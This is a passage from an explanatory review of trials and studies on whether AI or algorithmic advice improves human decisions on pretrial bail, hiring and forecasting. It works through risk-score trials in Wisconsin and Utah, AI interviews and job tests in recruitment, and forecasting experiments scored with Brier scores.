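Clinicians at Penda saved no time. In the first study, they typically spent 16.4 minutes on a visit with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, and the extra time was concentrated in visits where the tool had checked the notes many times. In the later trial, the typical consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. The tools' different uses may explain the contrast with ALLIANCE. Physicians in ALLIANCE could use the software's answer instead of searching, whereas clinicians at Penda had to do their usual work and then respond to the warnings.

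## Do risk scores improve judges' decisions?

In two US trials, judges agreed with a risk score's recommendation more often in cases where they saw it. In Wisconsin, seeing the recommendation did not measurably reduce their errors. In Utah, it led them to require bail less often. Whether that was an improvement depends on how bad it is to require bail unnecessarily compared with a new crime.

### The Public Safety Assessment

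Judges in dozens of US jurisdictions see the Public Safety Assessment soon after an arrest, when they decide whether to release a defendant until the case is resolved. Court staff calculate it from nine facts about the defendant's age, charges and criminal history, and do not use race or sex. It scores the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags an elevated risk of violent crime. The scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own rules for turning the scores into a recommendation (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*).

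The assessment is AI only in a broad sense. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, its weights appear to come from logistic regression, an old statistical method, with the results rounded to make scoring easy. They cite a review of six pretrial risk tools, including this one, that found areas under the curve between 0.64 and 0.73. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen person who offends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

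### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a judge releases 750 of 1,000 defendants without bail, and 190 of them commit a new crime. Those 190 errors are visible. The judge also made an error with any of the other 250 who would not have committed a new crime if released, but nobody can count those errors because of the selective labels problem described earlier.

These 250 people would not necessarily have offended at the same rate as released defendants with similar records. The judge may have required bail because of something the records leave out, such as a gang tattoo (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's example).

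*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that a trial can avoid this assumption. The paper counts two kinds of error: releasing someone who then offends, and requiring bail from someone who would not have offended if released. If researchers randomly select which cases come with advice, they can find the difference between the assisted and unassisted error rates without knowing either rate.

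An invented trial with 1,000 cases in each group shows why:

| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then offended | 190 | 170 |
| Released, did not offend | 560 | 580 |
| Bail required, so behaviour if released is unknown | 250 | 250 |

Because the groups were formed at random, each should include about the same number of people who would not offend if released. Unassisted judges released 560 of these people and needlessly required bail from the rest. Assisted judges released 580, so they needlessly required bail from 20 fewer people, whatever the total. They also released 20 fewer people who went on to offend, so they made 40 fewer errors in all.

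| *N* | Unassisted errors | Assisted errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 230 | 190 | −40 |
| 700 | 330 | 290 | −40 |
| 800 | 430 | 390 | −40 |

The general formula uses only outcomes that researchers can see:

change in errors = change in releases followed by a crime − change in releases not followed by a crime

Anyone who thinks needless bail is half as bad as a release followed by a crime can halve the last term.

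The method also requires advice to affect defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision. If judges told defendants that a computer had rated them dangerous, and the warning itself deterred some of them, the two groups would no longer have the same *N*. The advice given in one case must not affect other cases either, so Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only each defendant's first arrest in the study.

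### Why AI alone is harder to assess

No group in such a trial has its cases decided by the score alone, so researchers can only estimate a range for how well it would do. Suppose an unassisted judge disagrees with the score's recommendation in 290 of 1,000 cases. In 200 of them, the judge released someone for whom the recommendation was bail, and 50 of these people offended while 150 did not. Following the score would have avoided 50 errors but added 150, for a net increase of 100. In the other 90 cases, the judge required bail and the recommendation was release. Following the score would have avoided 90 errors if none of these people would have offended, and added 90 if all of them would have. The score alone would therefore have made between 10 and 190 more errors than the judge.

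Data from the assisted group can narrow this range. Suppose the recommendation was release for 600 people in each group. Unassisted judges released 510 of them, and 100 offended. Assisted judges released 530, of whom 103 offended and 427 did not. So in either group, between 103 and 173 people would offend if all 600 were released. Since 100 of those released by unassisted judges offended, between 3 and 73 of the 90 they detained would have offended if released. Following the score alone would then have led to between 16 and 156 more errors than the unassisted judges made.

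Researchers can apply the same reasoning to any algorithm that can run on the recorded facts, even one built after the trial.

### The trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, court commissioners (called judges in the research papers) decide on bail in hearings that typically last 3 to 7 minutes. They choose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which lets the defendant go without paying anything. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judge received a printout of the scores and the recommendation if the case number ended in an even digit.

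Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, from about 40% of the trial's cases. It is unclear how many judges decided them. The paper refers to "the judge", while the summary of the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), refers to "Commissioners" without giving a number. If only a few judges took part, the trial is weak evidence about how others would respond to risk scores.

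| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge released, recommendation was bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge required bail, recommendation was release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge required bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The rise in agreement was larger than chance would explain. The share of defendants who had to pay bail hardly changed, so the score mainly affected who had to pay. But the judges' error rate did not change significantly for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

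The score's effect on judges' errors remains uncertain. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports counts from a slightly earlier version of the same data. For every 1,000 cases, 213 releases were followed by a new crime with the score, compared with 224 without it, and 531 releases were not followed by one, compared with 524. By the formula above, the error rate was just under 2 percentage points lower with the score, with a simple 95% interval from about 9 points lower to 6 points higher. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences between defendants, which should narrow the range, and describe their estimates as relatively precise. Still, an improvement of a few points would have been easy to miss.

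The assumption about how advice affects behaviour is also in some doubt. Greiner and colleagues report that when a case came with a score, the office supervising released defendants normally used the recommended level of supervision. Without a score, it used its own judgement. If the recommended supervision prevented some crimes, the assisted judges' decisions would look better than they were.

### A harsher score

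The score's recommendation was bail in about 36% of cases, while judges required it in 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that always following the score would have led to substantially more needless bail. For violent crime, the overall error rate would also have been significantly higher than the judges'.

This test is hard to pass. Only about 5% of the defendants were arrested for a new violent crime, so a judge who never required bail would probably have had a lower error rate than either the score or the real judges. The recommendation also combines three risks, but each test counts only one kind of outcome.

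Giving the two errors different weights avoids part of this problem. For violent crime, unassisted judges did better than the score alone when needless bail was counted as at least 0.35 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. Below these thresholds the comparison was inconclusive, and the score alone was not clearly better at any weight tested, from 0.01 to 100.

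The best simple rule they found for reducing errors about new crime was to show judges the score only when the scores were relatively high and the violence flag was present. This would have lowered the error rate by about 1 percentage point compared with never showing it.

### Differences by race and sex

In their earlier analysis, Imai and colleagues found what they call suggestive evidence that the score made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards riskier men. Judges already required bail from men more often than from women of similar risk, and the score appeared to widen this gap. Only 400 of the 1,891 defendants were women, however. The researchers found no clear effect on racial differences.

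Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in judges' errors among women, men, white defendants or non-white defendants. But decisions based on the score alone would have been especially harsh on non-white defendants, with a large increase in needless bail. Requiring judges to follow the recommendation could therefore have created a racial disparity that did not appear when they could override it.

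### Why crime did not fall

The final report covers the whole trial, and its results are similar. Among defendants who scored 5 for risk of a new crime, judges gave signature bonds to 45% when they saw the score and 58% when they didn't. But among all defendants, 28% of those whose judges saw the scores committed a new crime, compared with 27% of the rest. Danser and colleagues also found no significant differences in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

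They offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. One is that the score predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The other is that bail made little difference to what defendants did. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would offend or miss court under a lenient decision but not under a stricter one.

If that is right, even good advice could barely affect crime. Suppose a score led judges to require bail from an extra 13% of defendants, the size of the shift among those with a score of 5. If the 5% who respond to bail were spread evenly among defendants, crime would fall by 13% × 5%, or about 0.65 percentage points. The trial could not have detected such a small change.

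The score may still have helped by leading judges to treat similar defendants more alike, which would be fairer even if crime did not change. In their interim report, Greiner and colleagues found that the type and amount of bail varied less among cases with a score. They did not test whether the cases that were treated more alike should have been.

In January 2020, before the final results were in, the county began printing scores for all eligible defendants in custody, according to a memo by a county official, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019).

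### A more lenient score in Utah

A larger trial in four Utah counties tested the same assessment under different conditions, with judges making the first bail decision from written files, without a hearing. They saw the charges, the arresting officer's sworn statement, any criminal records they chose to look up and, for a random selection of defendants, the score. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests and followed the defendants for two years.

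Here the judges were much harsher than the score. The published percentages imply that they agreed with its recommendation in only 42% of cases without seeing it and 48% with it. They also allow the same calculation as for Wisconsin:

| For every 1,000 cases | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Bail required | 817 | 764 |
| Released, then arrested for a new crime | 22 | 30 |
| Released, no new crime | 161 | 206 |

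With the score, judges made about 8 more releases that were followed by a crime and 45 fewer needless demands for bail. Their error rate was nearly 4 percentage points lower, with a rough interval of 2 to 5 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Someone who thinks a release followed by a crime is more than about five times as bad as needless bail would still prefer the decisions made without the score.

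The judges' decisions may have improved because the score made them more lenient, not because it helped them choose whom to release. Only about one defendant in six was arrested for a new crime within two years, and the judges were requiring bail from four in five. Anything that made them more lenient would probably have reduced needless bail, even a reminder that most defendants do not reoffend. Adding a third group of judges who saw that reminder instead of the score would help separate the effect of the score's information from the effect of leniency.

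This may also explain why the two trials differ. In Utah, the score was more lenient than the judges and moved them towards release. In Wisconsin, it was harsher than the judges, and the overall use of bail stayed the same.

### Counting what bail would prevent

The error rates so far treat bail as correct for anyone who would offend if released, whether or not bail would stop them. Imai and colleagues argue that a judge needs to know what would happen under each decision. They divide defendants into four types:

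| Type | Offends if released | Offends if bail is required | Effect of bail on crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | None |
| Preventable | Yes | No | Prevents a crime |
| Backlash | No | Yes | Causes a crime |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | None |

The "backlash" type might include someone who turns to crime because paying bail left them short of money. A risk score does not distinguish "preventable" people from "hopeless" ones, because both offend if released. A "triage score" would estimate the chance that a defendant belongs to each type. Imai and colleagues used this idea to evaluate decisions in the Utah trial, but they did not build a triage score.

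Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of offending if released. Bail would lower the chance to 10% for one of them and leave it at 40% for the other. If requiring bail is a fifth as bad as a crime, the expected costs are:

| | Cost of release | Cost of bail |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant who responds to bail | 0.4 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 |
| Defendant who does not | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 |

The judge should require bail from the first defendant and release the second, although their risk scores would be the same.

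In Utah, this approach means counting new crimes by people who had to pay bail as well as by those released without it. The published percentages imply that 16.3% of all defendants were arrested for a new crime when judges did not see the score and 17.1% when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the differences are real effects of the score, then for every 1,000 defendants it spared 53 from bail and led to about 8 more arrests. On those figures, judges made better decisions with the score if requiring bail from one person is more than about a sixth as bad as one new crime.

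Imai and colleagues tried many combinations of penalties for different outcomes. The larger the penalty they assigned to bail, the more often the assisted decisions scored better. They also added a penalty for "regret", which applies when a different decision would have led to no crime. A small regret penalty generally favoured the assisted decisions, because the unassisted judges required bail needlessly more often. Larger regret penalties helped the assisted decisions less, because they also count against releasing people whom bail would have deterred from crime. For some combinations, the researchers could not tell from the data which decisions were better.

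The best policy also depended on how the researchers weighted the outcomes. When they gave weight to court dates that people missed despite paying bail, the best simple rule sometimes required bail from substantially fewer defendants.

Random assignment is enough to compare assisted and unassisted judges in this way when the only choices are release and bail. Assessing the score alone or finding the best rule also requires assuming that, among cases that look the same on paper, the judge's decision is unrelated to how the defendant would behave. This assumption is more believable in Utah than in Wisconsin, because the researchers obtained the files that the judges saw, including the officers' statements. In a courtroom, a judge may also react to a defendant's manner or a lawyer's argument, which no file records.

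### Studies without a trial

Most research on risk scores in court relies on existing records. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review studies by Kleinberg and colleagues, Angelova and colleagues, and Stevenson and Doleac, along with a meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues. Each depends on an assumption that a trial of advice can avoid:

| Study | Main finding | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues, bail | An algorithm alone could cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9% | Judges receive similar mixes of cases, and the researchers' guesses about people whom even lenient judges jail are reasonable |
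| Angelova and colleagues, bail | Some judges do better than the algorithm's recommendations | Judges receive similar mixes of cases |
| Stevenson and Doleac, sentencing in Virginia | Always following the tool would have shortened sentences and slightly raised reoffending | Prisoners would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score |
| Viljoen and colleagues, 22 studies | Less imprisonment and less reoffending where courts use risk tools | Nothing else explains the difference |

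Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between judges to deal with selective labels. Suppose courts assign cases at random, and lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants while strict judges release 80. An algorithm starts with the lenient judges' 90, whose later behaviour is known, and chooses the 10 riskiest to jail. If the remaining 80 commit fewer crimes than the 80 whom the strict judges released, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judges.

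The real judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed more people from across the whole range of risk, rather than mainly those at highest risk. Even an algorithm trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, which suggests much of their error came from applying their own criteria unevenly. The risk-prediction algorithm could achieve its simulated gains without widening racial disparities, and could also reduce them.

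In Wisconsin, by contrast, the score alone did worse than the judges, perhaps because its recommendation came from a simple points system and was stricter than they were. Kleinberg and colleagues used a more flexible machine-learning method, and a simulation can make an algorithm exactly as strict as the judges it is compared with. Their study shows how much better an algorithm's decisions might be, but not whether judges would follow its advice.

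### Good and bad overrides

Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. The judges who did better than the algorithm seemed to use relevant information it lacked. They were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although having one did not strongly predict that a defendant would offend or miss court.

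Banning overrides would prevent good ones as well as bad ones. A court could instead tell judges which of their reasons for overriding had proved useful. But with only 62 judges, the differences between the better and worse ones are uncertain. It would also take a trial to show whether such feedback changes judges' decisions.

In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient departures from the sentencing tool's advice. Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences than the advice implied, a possible sign of racial bias. Overrides may have added to racial disparity in Virginia, although they may have limited it in Wisconsin.

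The tool's influence in Virginia also declined over time, whereas one would expect it to grow if judges had gradually come to accept the tool's advice without thinking. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. But a low rate of agreement cannot rule out over-reliance, for the reasons given earlier.

### Reforms that arrive together

The pooled results look more favorable than the trial results. Viljoen and colleagues found that the odds of imprisonment were 37% lower where courts used risk tools, and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower. If 40% of defendants would otherwise have gone to prison, the first figure implies a fall to about 30%. But Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the 22 studies to be at serious risk of bias and rated the overall evidence as weak.

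Studies that compare outcomes before and after a risk score is introduced can attribute the effects of other reforms to the score. In Dane County, according to Greiner and colleagues, a rule that took effect ten months before the score cut the typical wait between arrival at the jail and the first hearing from 64.5 hours to 47.7. The county also began offering text-message reminders of court dates at about the time it introduced the score. A before-and-after study could have credited the score with less time in jail and fewer missed court dates. In the trial, these reforms applied to both groups, and neither time in jail nor missed court dates differed significantly between them.

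The evidence on race is also thin. Lawson and colleagues reviewed 21 articles and found little sign that risk tools affect racial or ethnic groups differently, but few of the studies were high quality. In an experiment by Green and Chen, where participants made no real decisions, an algorithm's advice reduced false alarms about both black and white defendants, but its effect on predictions about high-risk defendants differed by race. Participants who saw the advice predicted crime more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone, so the advice produced augmentation without complementarity.

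### Language models in court

Ben-Michael and colleagues also used the Wisconsin data to test the language model Llama 3. They gave it the facts behind each defendant's score and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Its choices were harsher than the judges' and would have required needless bail more often for both men and women, and for both white and non-white defendants.

The test used one prompt and a model that newer ones have since outperformed. The researchers did not give the model the outcomes of past cases, which might have shown it how few defendants commit violent crimes. The method works for any algorithm, so others could test a current model on the same cases.

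Such a test would still evaluate AI alone. A trial of language-model advice could follow the Wisconsin design, but it should measure decisions separately from written work. A language model might help a judge write a clearer ruling in less time without changing the decision, or its fluent draft might persuade the judge to make a worse one.

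## Does AI advice lead to better hiring?

Job tests have helped employers hire people who stay longer, and reports from AI interviews have helped recruiters shortlist people who do better in a final interview. There is much less evidence on whether the people hired do better work. Several of the best-known studies test an AI that takes over part of a recruiter's job, rather than one that only advises the recruiter.

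### What counts as a better hire?

| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Time in the job | Good workers may leave for better jobs, and poor ones may stay |
| Output | Easy to count for data entry, but not for teamwork or management |
| Passing a later interview | Some people interview better than they work |
| Agreement with experts | Experts may share the recruiters' prejudices |
| Equal treatment of equal candidates | An employer who hired at random would also meet this standard |

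Tenure and output also suffer from the selective labels problem, since an employer sees them only for the people it hired.

The result can also depend on whether researchers count per applicant or per hire. Suppose two recruiters each see 1,000 applicants. One hires 50 people, of whom 45 stay for a year, and the other hires 100, of whom 80 stay. The first recruiter has the better retention rate (90%, compared with 80%), but the second has made 35 more hires who stayed for a year.

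### Job tests and the managers who overrode them

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire, and an algorithm based on the records of past workers rated them green (high potential), yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred. The firms introduced this test at different sites at different times, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it while allowing for differences between sites and months.

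People hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. The typical worker in the data stayed only 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training, so a longer stay was valuable to these firms. Measured by length of stay, the advice improved hiring in ordinary use. It made no clear difference to output per hour, which only six of the firms recorded. The firms had chosen to buy the test, and others might gain less from it.

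The researchers then examined whether managers improved on the test by overriding it. They counted an exception each time a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one, and divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow applicant was hired over two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the exception rate is 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

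Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same site and found that those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. For each standard deviation increase in a manager's exception rate (roughly 10 percentage points), the people hired stayed about 6% less time. A manager may have good reasons for an exception, because an interview might reveal that a yellow applicant is unusually keen or that a green one plans to move away. But if managers made exceptions only when they had such knowledge, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer. The researchers conclude that managers often overrode the test because they were biased or mistaken.

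Private knowledge could still explain some of this pattern. If a manager's green applicants are weak one month, it may be right to hire yellows, even though they will leave sooner than the site's usual recruits. The researchers therefore compared people from the same pool. Green applicants whom a manager passed over but hired in a later month stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, although that difference could be due to chance. When managers hired a red applicant first, the greens they passed over stayed about 14% longer than the red applicant, and the yellows about 12% longer. But this comparison includes only passed-over applicants who were eventually hired, and those who were never hired might have left sooner.

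The records also do not show job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down looks the same as one who ignored the test. But the pattern held when the researchers looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as hires. Managers who made more exceptions did not seem to be accepting shorter tenure in exchange for higher productivity, because their hires' output was no higher.

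These results suggest that managers overrode the test too often, but not that they should never override it. A manager who makes a few well-judged exceptions might do better than one who makes none, even if one who makes many does worse than both. A firm could find out by randomly varying how many exceptions each manager may make.

### When AI does the screening or the interview

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes a field experiment with an algorithm that screens résumés. The algorithm could override human decisions, so the experiment tested automated screening, not advice. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) report in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* that Cowgill's algorithm selected better candidates than human reviewers did and led to more interviews for people with unconventional backgrounds.

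Cowgill argues that an algorithm trained on past hiring can remove recruiters' biases only if their decisions were inconsistent enough. For example, the algorithm can learn about applicants from little-known colleges only if recruiters occasionally let one through, because otherwise the employer has no record of how such people perform.

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested having AI gather information for recruiters' hiring decisions. A recruitment firm in the Philippines randomly assigned 53,660 applications for customer service jobs to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI that spoke to applicants by phone. Applicants then took a standardised test, and in both groups a human recruiter decided whether to offer them a job.

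| For every 1,000 applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Job offers | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed after a month | 46 | 54 |

All three differences are too large to be due to chance. The AI interviews led to more hires, but in both groups about 82% of the people who started the job were still there a month later. Having more hires helps a firm with constant vacancies, as this one had. A firm with only ten jobs to fill would still end up with ten workers, who would be about as likely to stay whichever kind of interview it used.

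Among everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never started the job, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to stay. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* incorrectly reports this figure as applying only to people who started.

A month is also a short time to judge a worker. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the AI interviews did not reduce the productivity of the people hired. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment firm after the study ended.

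Jabarian and Henkel think the AI helped by collecting more useful information. It covered at least ten of the 14 topics in the interview guide in 50% of its interviews, while human recruiters did so in 25% of theirs. However, 5% of applicants refused to continue with an AI, and technical faults affected another 7% of interviews.

However, the trial changed who judged the interview as well as who conducted it. In interviews led by a recruiter, the same recruiter judged the applicant, whereas in interviews led by the AI, a recruiter who had taken no part did. Recruiters gave the applicants interviewed by the AI higher interview scores, but relied less on those scores and more on the language test when deciding whom to hire. Some of the rise in offers may therefore come from separating interviewing from judging. The researchers could check this by adding a group in which one recruiter conducts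 the interview and another judges it.

### Giving recruiters an AI's report

Aka and colleagues came closer to testing advice in two experiments on a recruitment platform that employs two of the researchers. In the first, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an interview with a language model, which rated their skills. The researchers randomly divided the applicants into two groups. Recruiters for both groups saw each résumé and a score for how well it matched the job, but only one group's recruiters also saw the AI's reports. A hiring manager then interviewed the applicants shortlisted from each group without knowing which recruiters had seen the reports.

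Of the people recruiters shortlisted with the report, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. Only 140 people reached this stage, so the 95% interval for the difference is wide, from about 1 to 34 percentage points. Each recruiter worked in only one of the two conditions, so differences in skill between recruiters may also explain some of the gap.

The report probably helped because the résumé scores barely distinguished the best applicants from one another. Recruiters who had the report chose people whose résumé scores were about 6 points lower but whom the AI rated higher on the skills the job required. Nobody drew up a shortlist from the AI's ratings alone, so the experiment can't show whether the recruiters' own judgement added anything.

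The second experiment tested a whole hiring process. The researchers randomly selected 25,536 of 34,493 applicants for a junior software job and invited them to take the AI interview before a recruiter considered them. Of the finalists from this group, 54% passed the last interview, compared with 34% of the other finalists. Each group had 35 finalists, so the difference could be due to chance.

This comparison also mixes the value of the report with the effect of losing applicants, because only 25% of those invited completed the AI interview. Those who completed it may have wanted a job more than those who didn't. Five months later, 21% of applicants who had failed the AI interview listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who had not completed it.

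Both experiments measured success by whether applicants passed another interview. Someone who talks well about their work may impress both an AI and a manager without being any better at the job. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026) reduces this problem by tracking how applicants later fared in the labour market. The AI's assessments predicted their employment success substantially better than human recruiters' assessments did. This suggests that the AI had useful information to offer, but the recruiters worked without its advice, so the result doesn't show whether they would have used it well.

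Aka and colleagues note that, in the same experiment, requiring an interview that an AI would assess cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53%. Women and the most qualified applicants were especially likely to drop out. An employer who looked only at the applicants who finished would not notice this loss.

### Do recruiters stop checking good advice?

In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters judged job applications built from the records of people who had taken an international test of adult skills. The recruiters had to choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Because Dell'Acqua had each person's real test result, every decision had a correct answer that did not depend on an expert's opinion or on who got the job.

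Some recruiters worked without AI. The others learned how accurate their AI was and practised with it before the main task. Dell'Acqua predicted that a better AI could lead to worse decisions, because recruiters would stop checking it. Suppose that careful checking always reveals the right answer, but a recruiter thinks it is worth the effort only when the AI has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the recruiter will check every case and get them all right, but if it is right 85% of the time, the recruiter will check none and get 85% right.

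| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Perfect | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters did spend more time when they had the weaker AI, but the extra effort achieved far less than in the example. Their accuracy was only 3 percentage points higher than that of unassisted recruiters. It was 1 point higher than that of recruiters with the better AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the weaker AI led to better decisions comes from a second measure, which also accounts for how confident recruiters were in each answer. The difference on that measure was borderline statistically significant.

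In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) doubts that the result would replicate. Dell’Acqua told one group of recruiters that their AI had performed "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the other that theirs had performed "well" with "some mistakes". The recruiters may have responded to this wording instead of the accuracy figures. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving both groups the same description and changing only the accuracy figure.

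Collins also points out that recruiters with the 85% AI would have done about 10 points better by copying it. They must have overridden correct advice far more often than wrong advice. Even recruiters who heard that their AI was right more than 99% of the time made the wrong decision in about 15% of cases. The perfect AI raised accuracy by 17 points among less experienced recruiters but only 11 points among more experienced ones, who may have trusted their own judgement more.

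Collins would remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one. But few employers hire for a single skill that a test has already measured. When a job also requires reliability or tact, a recruiter may have more to add, but researchers will find it harder to tell whether the recruiter was right.

### Biased recommendations and equal treatment

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, measured how much advice influenced people's decisions, not whether it made them more accurate. They had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations with help from simulated AI systems that favoured candidates of particular races. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes how closely people's choices matched such recommendations, and reports that people who first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting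 task for unconscious associations, chose candidates the AI was biased against 13% more often.

The experiment had no job performance data, so it can't show how much worse the resulting hires would have been. But equal treatment matters even if two candidates would do the job equally well. If people usually go along with a biased recommendation, giving them the final say does little to prevent discrimination.

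AI advice can also lead evaluators to treat men and women more equally. In an experiment by Mallory Avery and co-authors, evaluators rated women below men when they had no AI scores, and showing them the scores closed the gap. If the men and women were equally qualified, the ratings became more accurate on average. But evaluators could give both groups the same average rating without identifying the best candidates in either.

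Other research on language models in hiring leaves out the recruiter. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* (2025) describes an experiment that tested five models for racial and gender bias in screening applicants. A biased model may give biased advice, but the harm depends on how often recruiters would follow it and whom they would have chosen without it.

Researchers also measure how applicants feel about the hiring process. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites two studies in which applicants reacted better to an employer when a human manager reviewed an AI's rejection. An employer could get that benefit even if the managers never overturned a wrong decision.

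## Does AI advice improve forecasts?

In a 2023 experiment, people who could consult a capable language model made smaller forecasting errors than people with a weaker one. However, formulas that combine human and AI forecasts have a better record than people who look at an AI's forecast and then decide for themselves. The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as expert human forecasters, so people have less to add.

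### Events as the reference standard

Forecasting is an unusually clean test of advice because events show whether each forecast was right. A researcher who asks volunteers whether a central bank will cut interest rates next month can wait for the bank's decision instead of convening an expert panel to judge their answers. The forecasts also don't affect the bank's decision, so the researcher learns the outcome whatever the volunteers predicted. This avoids the selective labels problem that arises with bail.

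Forecasters usually give probabilities, which researchers grade with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Researchers average it over all the questions, and lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose advice moves a forecast from 60% to 80%:

| | Score at 60% | Score at 80% | Effect of the advice |
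|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | 0.12 better |
| Event does not happen | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 | 0.28 worse |

The change improves the score on average only if the event's real chance is above 70%. Even if the real chance is 80%, the advice will make the score worse one time in five, so a single question can't show whether the advice was good. Over many such questions the average gain would be 0.04, and researchers would need about 125 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the real chance were 65% and the advice moved forecasts from 60% to 65%, they would need about 2,850 questions.

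Those questions must also be independent. If 20 questions all depend on who wins one election, a forecaster could get them all right just by guessing the winner. For this reason, *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) groups its 4,974 questions into 4,119 clusters of related events.

Testing an AI on past events is quicker than testing it on future ones, but riskier because the answers may leak. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. The model may have learned the outcome during training, or its inputs may include information that nobody had at the time, such as a statistics office's later revisions to economic figures. Either would exaggerate how much the AI could help people with real forecasts. Tiwari and colleagues used only models whose training data ended at least 31 days before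 the forecast date, but acknowledge that this cannot rule out every leak.

### An experiment with a deliberately poor assistant

For *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 online participants in November 2023 to forecast six numbers for the end of December. Everyone had to consult an assistant at least once. One group had GPT-4 Turbo with instructions based on the habits of superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments. A second group had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

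The table shows average errors, measured in units of the typical spread of errors in the control group:

| Forecast | Control | Good assistant | Poor assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Computing power of the Bitcoin network | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
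| Dollar–rouble exchange rate | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Errors were 24% lower with the good assistant and 28% lower with the poor one, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the researchers asked both assistants for forecasts directly, the poor one was less accurate on all six questions, and its figure for migrants was 471% too high.

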